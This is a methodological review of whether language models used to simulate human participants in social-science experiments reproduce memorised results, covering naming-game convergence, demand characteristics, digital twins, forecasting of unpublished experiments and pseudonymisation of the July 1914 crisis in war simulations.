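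The simplest one is that the models recognise the experiment. Barrie and Törnberg gave the game's rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether the set-up resembled any model or theory in social science, what the best move is after a success, and how the game would "converge globally". Most models identified a coordination game, in which players do well by making the same choice, and most said that a player should repeat a successful choice. Fewer, though still many, predicted how the game would end. GPT-4.1 described a coordination game and the formation of social conventions, but did not use the term "naming game".

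This premise holds, with some reservations. The questions are leading, because they imply that a related theory exists, that there is a best move, and that the game converges. Barrie and Törnberg also did not ask the same questions about an invented game with no literature behind it, so it is unclear how readily the models would have found an analogy for any game. Still, GPT-4.1 very likely knows about coordination games.

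The models also know the best move, but this is weak evidence of contamination because the answer follows from the rules in the prompt. Suppose a player has just matched on F and thinks the partner will choose F again with probability $p$, and otherwise J. Choosing F then yields $100p - 50(1-p) = 150p - 50$ points on average, and choosing J yields $100(1-p) - 50p = 100 - 150p$. F is better whenever $p$ is above one half, so a player who has never heard of game theory can choose it by assuming that the partner will probably repeat what worked.

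The argument depends on the premise that the models converge because they know that such groups converge. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, point out that GPT-4.1's prediction of "global" convergence was about two players. They then asked eight models, five times each, whether they were facing one player or a whole population, and every answer was one player. An agent that believes it has a single partner can hardly be acting out what it has read about populations.

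This is a strong reply, although it uses the same method as the criticism, since both ask the model directly. If a model's answer to a direct question does not show what it uses during the game, the same is true of "one player" as of "coordination game". The reply is more convincing because the prompt describes a game for two, so the answer agrees with everything the model was given.

Flint Ashery and her co-authors add that the move described as best in the models' answers would prevent a shared convention. Suppose players 1 and 2 match on F while players 3 and 4 match on J. If everyone keeps using the first name that succeeds, as rational players would according to GPT-4.1's answer, players 1 and 3 will fail every time they meet, and the group will stay divided. Since the groups did reach agreement, the agents must have been adjusting to their partners. But this rules out only strict use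 of the rule. Agents that usually repeat what worked and sometimes switch after a failure can bring a whole group to one name, and a model could have learned that habit from the literature on games.

The same distinction applies to the experiments with committed minorities, in which the researchers added a few agents that always used a different name. These agents could overturn an established convention, and groups of Llama 3.1 70B agents sometimes abandoned one even without them. These results count heavily against the idea that the agents were working towards a fixed ending. They do not show where the agents' readiness to adjust came from, because an agent that follows its recent experience will adopt a persistent minority's name whether it learned to do so from people's conduct or from a textbook.

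Barrie and Törnberg also object to how the simulation is programmed. After a match, it reduces an agent's list of names to the one that worked, which makes another match more likely regardless of what the model does. Flint Ashery and her co-authors answer that this rule is a standard part of the naming game, and that agreement within pairs does not explain agreement between them. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, a follow-up by the same group (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025), provides a better answer. Its agents can choose either of two words in every round, with a probability that depends on their last five rounds, and almost all of these groups also converged.

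### What the follow-up adds

The follow-up also helps show where the disagreement lies. With two words and a memory of five rounds, an agent can be in one of 1,365 states, counting the empty memory at the start. The researchers computed the model's probability of choosing each word in every state. They then simulated large groups by looking up these probabilities in a table, without running the model again, and checked that the results closely matched the direct experiments.

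Each agent in this simulation is a table of probabilities that contains no information about how the game ends. The groups still converge, so a convention can appear without a model recalling the ending. But the probabilities come from a trained model, and if that model learned from papers on coordination to repeat successful choices, the table reflects that influence. Contamination could therefore explain how one agent responds to its recent past, but the group's path from there follows from the probabilities and chance.

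Some of the group results would be hard to find in any training text. A single Llama agent slightly preferred the word "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended towards "gay". Given "her" and "his", groups built from two of the models settled on "her" and groups built from two others settled on "his", although the individual agents had nearly the same starting preferences. For the pair "old" and "young", large groups of Llama agents often failed to agree, whereas agents merely reproducing the textbook result would have converged.

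Chance determines much of the outcome in small groups. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) examines whether agreement among models reflects reasoning, bias or chance, and shows 24 copies of GPT-4o settling on one of three names. But Flint and colleagues found that above a certain group size, every group that reaches agreement settles on the same word. The threshold ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Above it, training determines the result because interaction magnifies the models' small preferences, but this counts as bias rather than memorisation.

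Anagnou and Salge point to a third explanation that both sides of the dispute underplay. The prompt gives the agents their goal and their payoffs, and formal models have long predicted that such payoffs produce conventions. The prompt also asks which action Player 1 *should* choose and reminds the model to examine the history. This is a request for good advice, and a sensible adviser would recommend the names that have been working. The experiment thus shows that models can sustain a convention when rewarded for it. Even if no model had ever read about the naming game, the experiment would offer much less evidence about whether models would form a convention as people do, without points to collect.

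### What asking the model can show

Barrie and Törnberg propose asking a model what it knows. This takes little effort, and a confident, detailed answer is good evidence that the model has the knowledge. That is a useful warning for a researcher who planned to treat the model as a naive participant. But as Flint Ashery and her co-authors note, a model may recognise a game and still take the prompt literally. They admit that this is difficult to test conclusively.

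How much recognition matters probably depends on whether there is a particular result to recall. A model can draw on published averages for offers in the ultimatum game, but no publication can show which of ten arbitrary names will win the naming game. Flint Ashery and her co-authors say they chose the naming game partly for this reason. When they asked models about their choices in the ultimatum game, in informal tests in early 2024, most answered that they had relied on existing research. However, a model may give a plausible account of its choice that has little to do with how it produced the choice.

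A model's failure to recognise a study does not guarantee that the study isn't steering it either, because the model may answer one question vaguely and another precisely. Changing a famous name does not necessarily show whether recognition affects behaviour. Anagnou and Salge discuss a simulation of the El Farol problem, in which people want to visit a bar only if it is not too crowded. When the researchers shortened "El Farol Bar" to "Bar", the agents behaved as before. This could mean that recognition had no effect on their behaviour, or that the model recognised the problem from its structure without the name.

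Stronger evidence comes from changing the cue and seeing whether the behaviour changes. Bose found that some classic effects appeared only when the prompt named the experiment. In those cases the name affected the behaviour, whether through gist recall or script knowledge.

### People who guess the aim

Psychologists faced this problem before language models existed. Participants in an experiment often try to work out what it is about, and may change their behaviour to fit. Martin Orne called the cues that reveal the aim "demand characteristics". According to *The PIMMUR Principles*, Orne reported in 1959 that an effect appeared only in participants who could state the experimenter's hypothesis.

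Knowing the aim does not always have such consequences, however. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) describes a framework in which a participant who knows the hypothesis must also want to comply and know how. It cites a study by Mummolo and Peterson, with more than 12,000 participants, in which telling people the hypothesis did not change the effects. If people can know what a researcher expects and still behave as they otherwise would, recognising an experiment is not enough reason on its own to dismiss a simulation.

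Models may be more easily swayed than people. Developers train them to give answers that users approve of, which may make them more likely to comply with what an experimenter seems to want. For a famous experiment, the literature also describes what participants did, which gives models a way to comply. This argument rests on how models are made, though, and none of the work discussed here repeats Mummolo and Peterson's study on models.

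Knowledge of theory can also affect how people play games. Barrie and Törnberg cite research in which economics students were more likely to reach the equilibrium, the outcome in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. They call this a human form of data leakage. The comparison is fair, but people who choose to study economics may already differ from others before they start. Barrie and Törnberg also cite the sociologist Anthony Giddens's observation that the concepts of social science can enter and change the practices they describe. Some influence of learned theory on behaviour is therefore normal in human data too.

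In most human samples, though, only some participants know the relevant theory, and a researcher can ask everyone afterwards what they thought the study was about and exclude those who guessed. *Can Humans Detect AI?* plans such a check. But a group of simulated participants is usually one model run many times, so if that model recognises the experiment, there may be no naive participants left to analyse.

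Experimenters working with people have therefore developed rules to keep participants from guessing a study's aim. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) applies several of them to prompts. One rule forbids participants to talk to each other, because they might work out the aim together. The paper also recommends instructions that reveal as little as possible about what the researcher hopes to find.

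### When hiding the design causes errors

Gui and Toubia (2023) argue the opposite in a marketing research paper, *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, saying that researchers should tell the model about the design. They asked GPT-4o mini to play a shopper and decide whether to buy each of 40 grocery products, at prices from zero to twice the normal level. They also asked about 1,000 people the same kind of question. People bought less as the price rose, while the model's purchases first rose and then fell.

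To find out why, Gui and Toubia asked the model to fill in details that the prompt had left open. When the current price was higher, the model also gave higher prices for the shopper's previous purchase and for competing products. Changing a price in a real experiment does not change a shopper's past, but the model invents a past that fits the price. The simulations therefore differed in the shopper's history and the competing prices as well as in the price being tested. Adding details about the shopper to the prompt helped only partly. Explaining the experimental design brought the predictions closer to the human results in every model they tested.

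This result is compatible with hiding the hypothesis, because a researcher can tell the model that the price was set at random without saying what effect to expect. In practice, though, a model that learns that the study varies the price can easily infer that it is about demand, and economics textbooks explain that demand usually falls as prices rise. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from script knowledge. A company that only wants a sales forecast may not mind, as long as the forecasts also hold for products outside the test. It matters more to a researcher who wants to know whether simulated shoppers respond to prices as people do, because a downward-sloping demand curve is weaker evidence of this when the model has been told that the price was randomised.

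## How memorisation distorts results when models stand in for people

Most researchers who simulate people want to learn something nobody has measured yet, such as how shoppers would react to a product that does not exist. If a model's answers match the results of earlier experiments, researchers take this as a reason to trust it on new questions. Hullman and colleagues call this approach "validate-then-simulate" and describe broad claims based on it. One team used models to reproduce the usual results of games that measure trust, and concluded that models could help to study human trust in general. The developers of Centaur, a model with extra training on psychology experiments, claimed that it could simulate behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words.

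A model that has stored the published results can pass a test on known experiments and still be useless for new ones. Two imaginary models illustrate this in an ultimatum game with 100 points to divide. The repeating model has stored only that first players offer about 45 points, and it gives this answer whatever the rules are. The generalising model has stored no results and works from general patterns in how people bargain, so it is always a few points off. The figures in the table are invented.

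| Game | People's average offer | Repeating model | Generalising model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published study A | 44 | 45 | 40 |
| Published study B | 47 | 45 | 51 |
| New rule: a refusal costs the first player only half the money | 31 | 45 | 36 |
| New rule: the second player hears the offer a week later | 52 | 45 | 47 |

On the published studies, the repeating model is off by 1.5 points on average and the generalising model by 4, so a researcher who keeps the better performer would wrongly choose the repeating model. Under the new rules, the repeating model is off by 10.5 points and the generalising model by 5. The repeating model also gives the same answer under both new rules, which would suggest that the choice of rule makes no difference, but people's average offers differ by 21 points between the two rules.

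### When a match is informative

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, work out when a test on some cases gives a fair picture of the rest. Their condition, which they call no training leakage, concerns the link between a scenario's presence in the training data and the researcher's decision to test the model on it. Let $q^{T}$ be the probability that a scenario was in the training data, and $q^{T\mid D}$ the same probability once one knows that the researcher picked it. The quantity

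$$\frac{q^{T\mid D}}{q^{T}}-1$$

is zero if the researcher's choice reveals nothing about the training data. If it is above zero for scenarios the model has seen, and the model does better on those, the test makes the model look more accurate than it is.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 possible scenarios were in the training data. The model's error is 2 points on those and 10 points on the others, so its true average error is $0.1 \times 2 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9.2$ points. A researcher tests it on 50 scenarios from well-known papers, 40 of which were in the training data, and measures an average error of $0.8 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 10 = 3.6$ points. For a scenario in the training data, the quantity above is $0.8/0.1 - 1 = 7$.

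Ludwig and his co-authors compare this to omitted-variable bias, which arises when a study leaves out a factor related to both the supposed cause and the outcome. Here the missing factor is the content of the training data, which the developers of the largest commercial models typically do not publish.

Hullman and colleagues explain a way around the condition. If the researcher had drawn the 50 scenarios at random from all 1,000, about five would have been in the training data, and the measured error would have averaged 9.2 points, including the effect of memorisation. Benjamin Manning and John Horton used this approach with economic games, defining a family of games and testing a random selection. Their estimate of the model's accuracy is sound even if the model had memorised some of the games, but it applies only to that family.

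Even a model that is accurate on average can misestimate differences between groups. Suppose a model overstates what Democrats give to charity by one dollar and understates what Republicans give by one dollar. If the groups are the same size, the errors cancel in the overall average, but the estimated gap between the parties is wrong by two dollars. Memorisation could cause such errors if the training data contained more about one group than the other. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration in which a model's labels were 90 per cent accurate, but the 95 per cent confidence intervals based on them contained the true value only about 40 per cent of the time.

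For these reasons they advise against simply substituting models for people when the aim is to confirm a hypothesis. They prefer statistical calibration, in which the researcher asks people some of the same questions, measures the error in the model's answers, and uses it to correct the larger simulated sample. If those questions are chosen at random, the correction accounts for memorisation along with every other source of error. However, this requires paying human participants, which many researchers hoped to avoid.

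Researchers rarely validate models on new scenarios, which is the most direct check. Hullman and colleagues cite a 2025 review of 53 studies that compared models with people. Only one of the studies, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, tested the models on scenarios they could not have seen.

### The simulated Milgram experiment

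The problem was apparent from the start. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2023; first released in 2022) reran four classic studies on the GPT models of the time. For Milgram's experiment, a program described the laboratory to the model and took it through the 30 shock levels. At each level the model wrote what the subject did next, and a second prompt classified the text as a shock or a refusal. Of 100 simulated subjects, 75 continued to the end, compared with 26 of Milgram's 40 (65 per cent). With samples this small, the ten-point gap could easily be chance. Refusals rose sharply at 300 volts, when the victim starts pounding on the wall.

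Aher and colleagues wrote that their models had almost certainly seen descriptions of the original studies, so they created new material for three of the four studies. They wrote an obedience scenario with a different setting, five general-knowledge questions, and 24 "garden path" sentences, which are grammatical but mislead the reader at first ("The old man the boat"). They kept the ultimatum game in its standard form, although bargaining games were the group that models recognised most easily in the later PIMMUR audit.

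A new obedience scenario stops a model from answering with Milgram's result, but it still has an authority figure ordering someone to do harm. A model with script knowledge could still recognise what such an experiment is supposed to show. In the ultimatum game, the smallest model accepted offers at much the same rate however low they were, while the largest closely followed the human pattern. Aher and colleagues took this to mean that larger models simulate people more faithfully, but larger models also memorise more, so the closer match could also come from memorisation.

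### Effects that appear only in their famous form

A false replication is a simulated result that agrees with a published one only because the model has memorised the published one. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) give the clearest recent example in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They built digital twins of real people from each person's answers to more than 500 questions, then gave the people and their twins 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. Several studies concerned well-known quirks of decision-making, including the default effect, people's tendency to stay with whatever option applies if they do nothing.

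The twins showed a strong default effect in a classic scenario, taken from a 2003 article on defaults and organ donation, but none in a newly designed one. Peng and colleagues attribute the difference to leakage from the training data. That is the most likely explanation, since a model that had learned how people respond to defaults should have shown the effect in both. But the evidence is a single pair of scenarios, which also differ in ways other than how well known they are.

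The twins also failed to show the attraction effect, in which adding a clearly inferior option makes people favour the option it resembles. Marketing researchers have written about this effect since 1982, so the model's training data surely included descriptions of it. Such descriptions are evidently not enough to make a twin show the effect, and the scenario may have to be familiar too. If so, a simulation will look more accurate when tested on textbook examples than on unfamiliar scenarios.

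### Too little variation

A model that repeats a published average gives nearly the same answer for everyone. In Peng and colleagues' studies, the twins' answers varied less than the people's in 154 of 164 outcomes. In *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a study for the Pew Research Center, Smith (2026) found that simulated survey respondents made some opinions look almost universal and exaggerated the differences between demographic groups.

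Too little variation in simulated responses can make a small effect look large even if the averages are right. Researchers often express an effect as the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals vary. If the standard deviation is 20 among real people but 5 in the simulation, a difference of 5 points is a small effect of 0.25 among people but a large one of 1.0 in the simulation. A researcher who used the simulation to plan a study would recruit about a sixteenth of the participants needed.

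However, uniform answers are weak evidence of memorisation, because post-training can produce them too. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) compared models before and after post-training on records of experiments with 208,021 participants. In almost every comparison, the model predicted people's responses less well after post-training. Both versions had the same pre-training data, so the difference must come from post-training. The difference was small on average, but in the Qwen family the effect size grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

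Post-training made the models' output more uniform, but it also made their most probable answers less accurate, so uniformity alone does not explain why the original models did better. Some of their advantage could come from memorisation, because models recite more training data before post-training and some of the experimental records may have been online. Still, too little variation in a simulation has at least two possible causes, memorisation and post-training, and changing the scenario would address only memorisation.

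Adding personal detail does not restore the variation. Peng and colleagues compared each twin, a model given information about one person, with that person and with the same model given no personal information. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' answers were on average 0.25 away from the person's but only 0.18 from those the model gave without personal information.

### Knowledge the simulated person would lack

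In the last of Aher and colleagues' studies, simulated participants estimated quantities such as the melting point of aluminium. People's guesses vary widely, although the median guess of a large group is often close to the truth. Most participants simulated by text-davinci-003 answered all ten questions exactly right, including 660 degrees for aluminium. Aher and colleagues call this hyper-accuracy distortion. They suspect that training for truthfulness caused it, since earlier GPT models did not show it. They also give the example of a story by GPT-4 in which a five-year-old works out that a drive to the moon at 60 miles per hour would take 3,982 hours.

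The researchers wrote five of the ten questions themselves, but this made no difference. Rewording a famous experiment can keep a model from recognising it, but a model can recall the melting point of aluminium however the question is worded. Madden (2025), in *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents*, points out that hyper-accuracy also reduces variation, because the answers cluster too tightly around the truth.

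The problem also appears in later models. Peng and colleagues used GPT-4.1, and their twins tended to answer factual questions perfectly when the people they simulated did not. This happened even though each twin's prompt included that person's answers to 85 questions on cognitive ability, which gave the model plenty of evidence of what the person could and could not do.

Excess knowledge can remove the effect a researcher is looking for. Suppose an experiment tests whether voters change their minds when they learn what a policy costs. If the simulated voters already act on the true figure, telling them the cost will not change their minds, and the researcher will conclude that information does not matter. The same problem arises in a simulation of July 1914 if a minister in Vienna behaves as if Britain were certain to enter the war.

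### Published findings and actual conduct

Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026) explain in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* that models learn about human behaviour both from the theories and results in the research literature and from everything else people write, including news, reviews and arguments about what to buy. The research literature is a selective record of how people behave, because journals have tended to prefer studies that found an effect. A model that relies on it will predict that most experiments will find an effect.

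The largest test of this kind that Hullman and colleagues cite covered 156 experiments in psychology and management. Models reproduced up to 81 per cent of the main effects. But up to 83 per cent of the effects that were not statistically significant in people were significant in the simulation. A model that produces an effect in nearly every case will reproduce most of the real ones, so the 81 per cent is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems.

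The false positives fit the idea that models tend to produce the results experiments are supposed to show. Peng and colleagues likewise found that twins' answers tended to follow the literature wherever it made a clear prediction. But low variation could also produce the false positives, because a significance test compares the size of an effect with the spread of the answers. If the simulated answers hardly vary, even a trivial difference will be statistically significant. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher would have to check whether the false effects lie in the direction the published theory predicts.

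### Horton and colleagues' defence

Horton and colleagues think critics make too much of memorisation. They compare the model to a student preparing for an exam in game theory. A weak student memorises that both players betray each other in the prisoner's dilemma, and doesn't know what to do when the payoffs change. A better student memorises the definition of a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's choice is the best reply to the others', and can apply it to any game. Horton and colleagues believe that models often resemble the better student, whose knowledge is also memorised but not shallow.

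The analogy explains well when memorisation does harm, but only testing a given model on new questions can show which student it resembles. The analogy also makes social science seem more reliable than it is. Someone who understands Nash equilibrium can derive the equilibria of a new game, because the concept is a definition. No theory of human behaviour is as dependable, so a model could master the published theories and still be wrong about people. Horton and colleagues partly concede this when they say that acting out a theory is useful if the theory is correct.

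They next argue that models disagree with people even on studies that were almost certainly in the training data. In a set of games that Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin published in 2002, one player chooses between two ways of dividing money. In one game, 52 per cent of people chose 400 each over a division with a larger total. Without further instructions, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek leaned towards the larger total across the games, while Llama 3 70B seemed more selfish. The models' choices differed considerably from people's.

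This finding shows that a model doesn't repeat every result it has read. It is weak evidence about famous results, though, because models memorise text mainly when it recurs. Milgram's obedience rate is in many textbooks, but few authors quote the share of people who chose one option in one of Charness and Rabin's games. The prompt also asked the models which division they preferred, which did little to elicit recall of what people had chosen. A model that gets a known study wrong has also failed the test meant to justify using it in place of people.

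Horton and colleagues accept that uninstructed models would predict new games poorly. They therefore tell each simulated player to care only about fairness, only about the total, or only about its own payoff, and mix the three types until the group's choices match the human ones. When they applied the mixture to more complicated games, the squared error fell from 0.182 to 0.094. Those games come from the same 2002 article, so they may also be in the models' training data. But the uninstructed models had the same training data and did worse, which suggests that the improvement came from the mixture rather than from recall.

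Part of the defence concerns an experiment by Ryan Oprea that became widely known only in 2024. Participants saw 100 closed boxes, some containing $25 and the rest nothing, and said how much the set was worth to them. In one condition, they would receive the contents of one randomly chosen box. In the other, the "mirror" condition, they would receive the average of all the boxes. If ten boxes contain $25, the mirror pays exactly $2.50, with no risk.

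People nevertheless made the same errors in both conditions. They valued the set too highly when few boxes were full and too little when most were, and they made the corresponding errors with losses. Economists usually attribute this pattern to people's attitudes to risk. Oprea argues that it comes from the difficulty of the problem, because the pattern also appears when there is no risk.

Horton and colleagues gave both conditions to five models, with different amounts of money and 19 different proportions of full boxes. Whenever a model showed the pattern in the risky condition, it also showed it in the mirror condition. The three more capable models mostly gave the correct value, but showed the pattern clearly when the prompt described them as "very bad at math". Horton and colleagues consider recall of Oprea's article unlikely, because the mirror condition was new and they had changed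 the numbers. They also searched the literature and found no well-established link between poor mathematics and this pattern of errors.

Horton and colleagues are probably right about recall, but the models may not have needed to learn how people value gambles either. If 5 of 100 boxes hold $50, the correct value is $2.50, and a bad guess has far more room to be too high than too low. If 95 boxes are full, it has far more room to be too low. A model that did its sums badly, as instructed, could therefore produce the whole pattern. It might also have mistaken the mirror for an ordinary lottery, as some critics think Oprea's human participants did, and drawn on decades of writing about lotteries. Horton and colleagues say that only human data can settle the dispute about those participants.

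They also tested for memorisation by varying a well-known question about fairness, in which a shop raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a storm. They gave GPT-4 political identities, from socialist to libertarian, and found that it was more tolerant of the increase when given a right-wing identity. The broad pattern held when they translated the question into ten languages, when they replaced the shovels with bread or sunscreen, and even when they used ten versions that GPT-4 had written specifically to break the pattern.

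The answers therefore do not depend on the words of the original question. But there is no human result to compare the pattern with, because the original study did not report its participants' politics and nobody asked people the new versions. A model could produce the pattern from the stereotype that socialists dislike high prices and libertarians do not mind them. In about half of the combinations of politics and price in the original version, all 100 simulated respondents gave the same answer, which is more agreement than one would expect from real socialists or libertarians.

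### Experiments the models could not have read

Better evidence comes from experiments whose results were not public when the model's training ended. In their 2024 working paper, Hewitt and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, had GPT-4 simulate the participants, and compared the predicted effect of each treatment with the real one. The correlation was 0.85, and human forecasters did no better. The published version, *Large language models can predict results social science experiments*, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. It reports that correlations remained high for studies that had not been published or posted by GPT-4's training cutoff.

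A model that only repeated published results could not have predicted the results of unpublished experiments. This finding is therefore the strongest evidence against the idea that simulations work only when the model has seen the results in training. It is weaker evidence against the model relying on script knowledge, because an unpublished experiment can still test a familiar idea with familiar materials.

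The correlation also doesn't show whether the predictions are the right size, only whether they rise and fall with the real effects. If three treatments change opinions by 1, 2 and 3 points and the model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect even though every prediction is twice the real effect. GPT-4 did systematically overestimate the effects. A researcher could use it to decide which of several messages to test first, but not to estimate how much any of them would change opinions.

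The correlations were lower in a second collection of 15 megastudies, which are large experiments that test many treatments at once. The model did about as well there as the pooled forecasts of experts.

Chen, Hu and Lu (2024), in *Simulating Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, ran a similar check on experiments in everyday settings such as workplaces and online shops. They used GPT-4 Turbo, whose training data ended in December 2023, in two roles. As an observer, the model read a description of an experiment and picked the real conclusion from three options, so guessing would score about 33 per cent. As a participant, it played the people in each group, and Chen and colleagues checked whether the difference between groups went in the right direction.

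| | 15 older papers | 5 papers from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Observer | 66% | 60.2% |
| Participant | 47.9% | 66.7% |

Chen and colleagues confirmed that no version of the five newer papers had been public before December 2023. They conclude that their method works on papers the model is unlikely to have seen, and that this probably reduces the threat from memorisation. If the scores had depended mainly on memorisation, both should have fallen on the newer papers, but the participant score rose.

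But five papers are too few to support much of a conclusion. The observer's scores on them were 90, 21, 80, 10 and 100 per cent, so the average has a standard error of about 19 percentage points. The participant score is based on 14 conclusions, because the simulation could not confirm or reject the other 12. Given this uncertainty, memorisation could have added 20 points to the scores on the older papers without showing up in the comparison.

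## Replacing names, places and dates with pseudonyms

Pseudonymisation means consistently replacing real names, and often places and dates, with invented ones (many papers call it anonymisation). In a simulation of the July 1914 crisis, for example, the researcher keeps the armies, alliances and grievances in the prompt but replaces the details that identify the crisis, hoping that the model will then have to reason from the situation instead of recalling what happened.

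Names are the natural place to start, because few other words are so closely tied to a single event. "Franz Ferdinand" appears mostly in texts about 1914, while "ultimatum" appears in accounts of hundreds of disputes. What a model has learned to predict after such a name therefore comes mostly from accounts of one event.

Even so, the models in Jiang and Ferraro's tests still recognised many excerpts with new names, probably because several ordinary clues can together identify a source as surely as a name can. Suppose a reader starts with 1,000 past crises in mind, all equally likely, so that the odds on the July Crisis are 1 to 999. Each clue multiplies the odds by a factor $L$, which is how many times more likely the clue is in an account of July 1914 than in an account of another crisis:

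$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times L_1 \times L_2 \times L_3 \times \dots$$

To use invented figures, the name "Franz Ferdinand" would multiply the odds that the crisis is the July Crisis by perhaps 100,000, which is enough to identify it. Without the name, the murder of an heir to a throne might multiply the odds by 100, an ultimatum with a two-day deadline by 20, and an ally's promise of unconditional support by 5. Together these three clues multiply the odds by 10,000, which makes the July Crisis about ten times as likely as all the other crises combined. A language model doesn't do this calculation explicitly, and real clues are not independent, but the arithmetic shows why an event can remain easy to recognise after the most obvious clue is removed.

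### What has to stay the same

A pseudonymised crisis is useful only if it is still the same crisis, so each actor needs one invented name that replaces everything writers call it. Histories refer to the government of Austria-Hungary as "Vienna", "the Dual Monarchy" and "the Habsburgs". If a researcher changes "Austria-Hungary" to "Norland" but overlooks "Vienna", the prompt still identifies the country. Changing "Vienna" to a second invented country would add a power that never existed. The order of replacement also matters, because a program that replaces "Austria" before "Austria-Hungary" will produce "Norland-Hungary".

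The pseudonymised version has to keep the original alliances, so that Germany's stand-in still backs Austria-Hungary's and Russia's still protects Serbia's. It also has to keep the order of events. Russia ordered general mobilisation two days after Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia, and reversing the two would make Russia look like the aggressor. The gaps between dates matter too, because governments decide differently under time pressure. Austria-Hungary gave Serbia 48 hours to answer its ultimatum, and a government with a month to reply could have looked for mediators. A researcher who changes the dates should therefore move them all by the same number of days.

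### July 1914 in disguise

Suppose the researcher first replaces the country names, so that Austria-Hungary becomes Norland, Serbia becomes Mareth, Germany becomes Halvia and Russia becomes Tessaria. If the prompt still mentions Sarajevo, Belgrade and Archduke Franz Ferdinand, those names reveal all four countries. The change might help in a very sparse prompt with no other proper names, but a detailed simulation seldom uses such a prompt.

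So the names of leaders and places have to be replaced too, along with titles such as "Kaiser" and "Tsar", which point to Germany and Russia almost as clearly as the rulers' names do. Even then, the date alone is enough to identify the event in an opening line such as "On 28 June 1914, a nationalist with helpers in Mareth shot the heir to the throne of Norland in the town of Velin."

Making every date 100 days later puts the murder on 6 October 1914, the ultimatum on 31 October and the declaration of war on 5 November. No famous crisis has those dates, but the year is still 1914, which is nearly enough for a model to connect a European crisis with the First World War. The researcher could move the story by decades instead, though telegrams, cavalry and mobilisation by railway would still place it around the turn of the twentieth century.

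Counting from the murder as day 0 removes the calendar dates and leaves only the intervals between events. The ultimatum comes after 25 days, and Austria-Hungary declares war on Serbia 5 days later. Germany declares war on Russia 4 days after that and on France 2 days later, and Britain declares war on Germany the next day. Probably no other crisis has this sequence of intervals, though it is unclear how readily a model would recognise the crisis from the numbers alone.

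The plot is familiar even without a date. A nationalist kills an heir, the empire sends a harsh ultimatum, the small neighbour accepts most of it, and the empire attacks anyway. The researcher can replace the murder with a bomb at an embassy and give the neighbour four days to answer. Each change makes the crisis harder to recognise but also slightly different, since a bomb at an embassy is less of an attack on the ruling family than the murder of an heir.

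Even after all these changes, the pattern of alliances still identifies the crisis. An empire with one powerful friend threatens a small country that has a powerful protector, and the protector has an ally on the friend's other border. The researcher cannot disguise this pattern, because the purpose of the simulation is to study how it affects the decision to go to war. A complete disguise is probably impossible for an event this famous.

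### The substitutions in WarAgent

Hua and colleagues renamed the countries in their 2023 simulation and slightly altered some facts, so that the model would not replay the real wars. For the First World War they list these substitutions:

| Original | Replacement |
|---|---|
| Britain, France, German Empire | Country B, Country F, Country G |
| Austria-Hungary, Serbia, Russia | Country A, Country S, Country R |
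| Ottoman Empire | Country O |
| United States | United States |
| Alsace-Lorraine | two iron mines |
| Dardanelles Strait | Allison Strait |
| Assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand | Assassination of the King of Country A |

This is a light disguise. Every renamed country keeps its initial, and the United States keeps its name. The British profile describes a small island with 46 million people, a large colony, and a navy bigger than the next two combined, and the listed substitutions would not remove these facts. A reader who knows that the United States stands aside while countries A, B, F, G, O, R and S arm themselves would hardly need to be told of the archduke's assassination to recognise the First World War.

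With these substitutions, GPT-4 produced a general war in all seven runs. In every run, Austria-Hungary fought Serbia and Russia, and Germany fought Russia. But France and Germany went to war in only five runs, and Britain and Germany in only one, so GPT-4 was not simply reproducing the history. The alliances resembled the real ones, but this is weak evidence of recall because a careful reader could work out the likely partners from the rivalries described in the profiles.

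Hua and colleagues ran two tests of whether the agents were relying on memorised history. In one, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 108 examples about an alternative history in which Austria-Hungary did not declare war in 1914 and no world war followed. They reasoned that if the simulation depended on memorised history, at least some of seven new runs should end in peace, but the runs still led to a general war.

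This result has several possible explanations. The extra examples used real names while the simulation used "Country A", so the model may never have connected the two. If so, the disguise worked. But 108 examples may also have been too few to displace what the model had learned from the many histories in its training data, or the model may have used script knowledge, since the prompt told the agents that they were playing a war game. GPT-3.5 was also poorly suited to the test. Its simulated wars made little sense even before the extra training (in one run Britain fought both France and Russia), so it could hardly show the effect of training on rewritten history.

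In the other test, they restored the real names and told the agents to replicate the historical record. The table compares how closely this test and the disguised simulation matched history, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model and version | Alliances | Declarations of war | Mobilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, disguised | 77.8 | 54.6 | 92.1 |
| GPT-4, real names | 97.4 | 14.2 | 100 |
| Claude 2, disguised | 60.7 | 16.8 | 98.0 |
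| Claude 2, real names | 97.4 | 18.7 | 100 |
| GPT-3.5, disguised | 43.3 | 7.8 | 78.1 |
| GPT-3.5, real names | 97.4 | 13.2 | 100 |

With the real names, all three models formed the same alliances by the second round. They scored low on declarations of war partly because they also reproduced memorised declarations from later in the conflict. Hua and colleagues also left Britain's declaration of 4 August off the list of historical wars they used for scoring, so even a perfect replay would have lost points. With pseudonyms, the results differed between models and between runs, and often included treaties that no country signed in 1914. Hua and colleagues conclude that the pseudonyms kept the simulation original.

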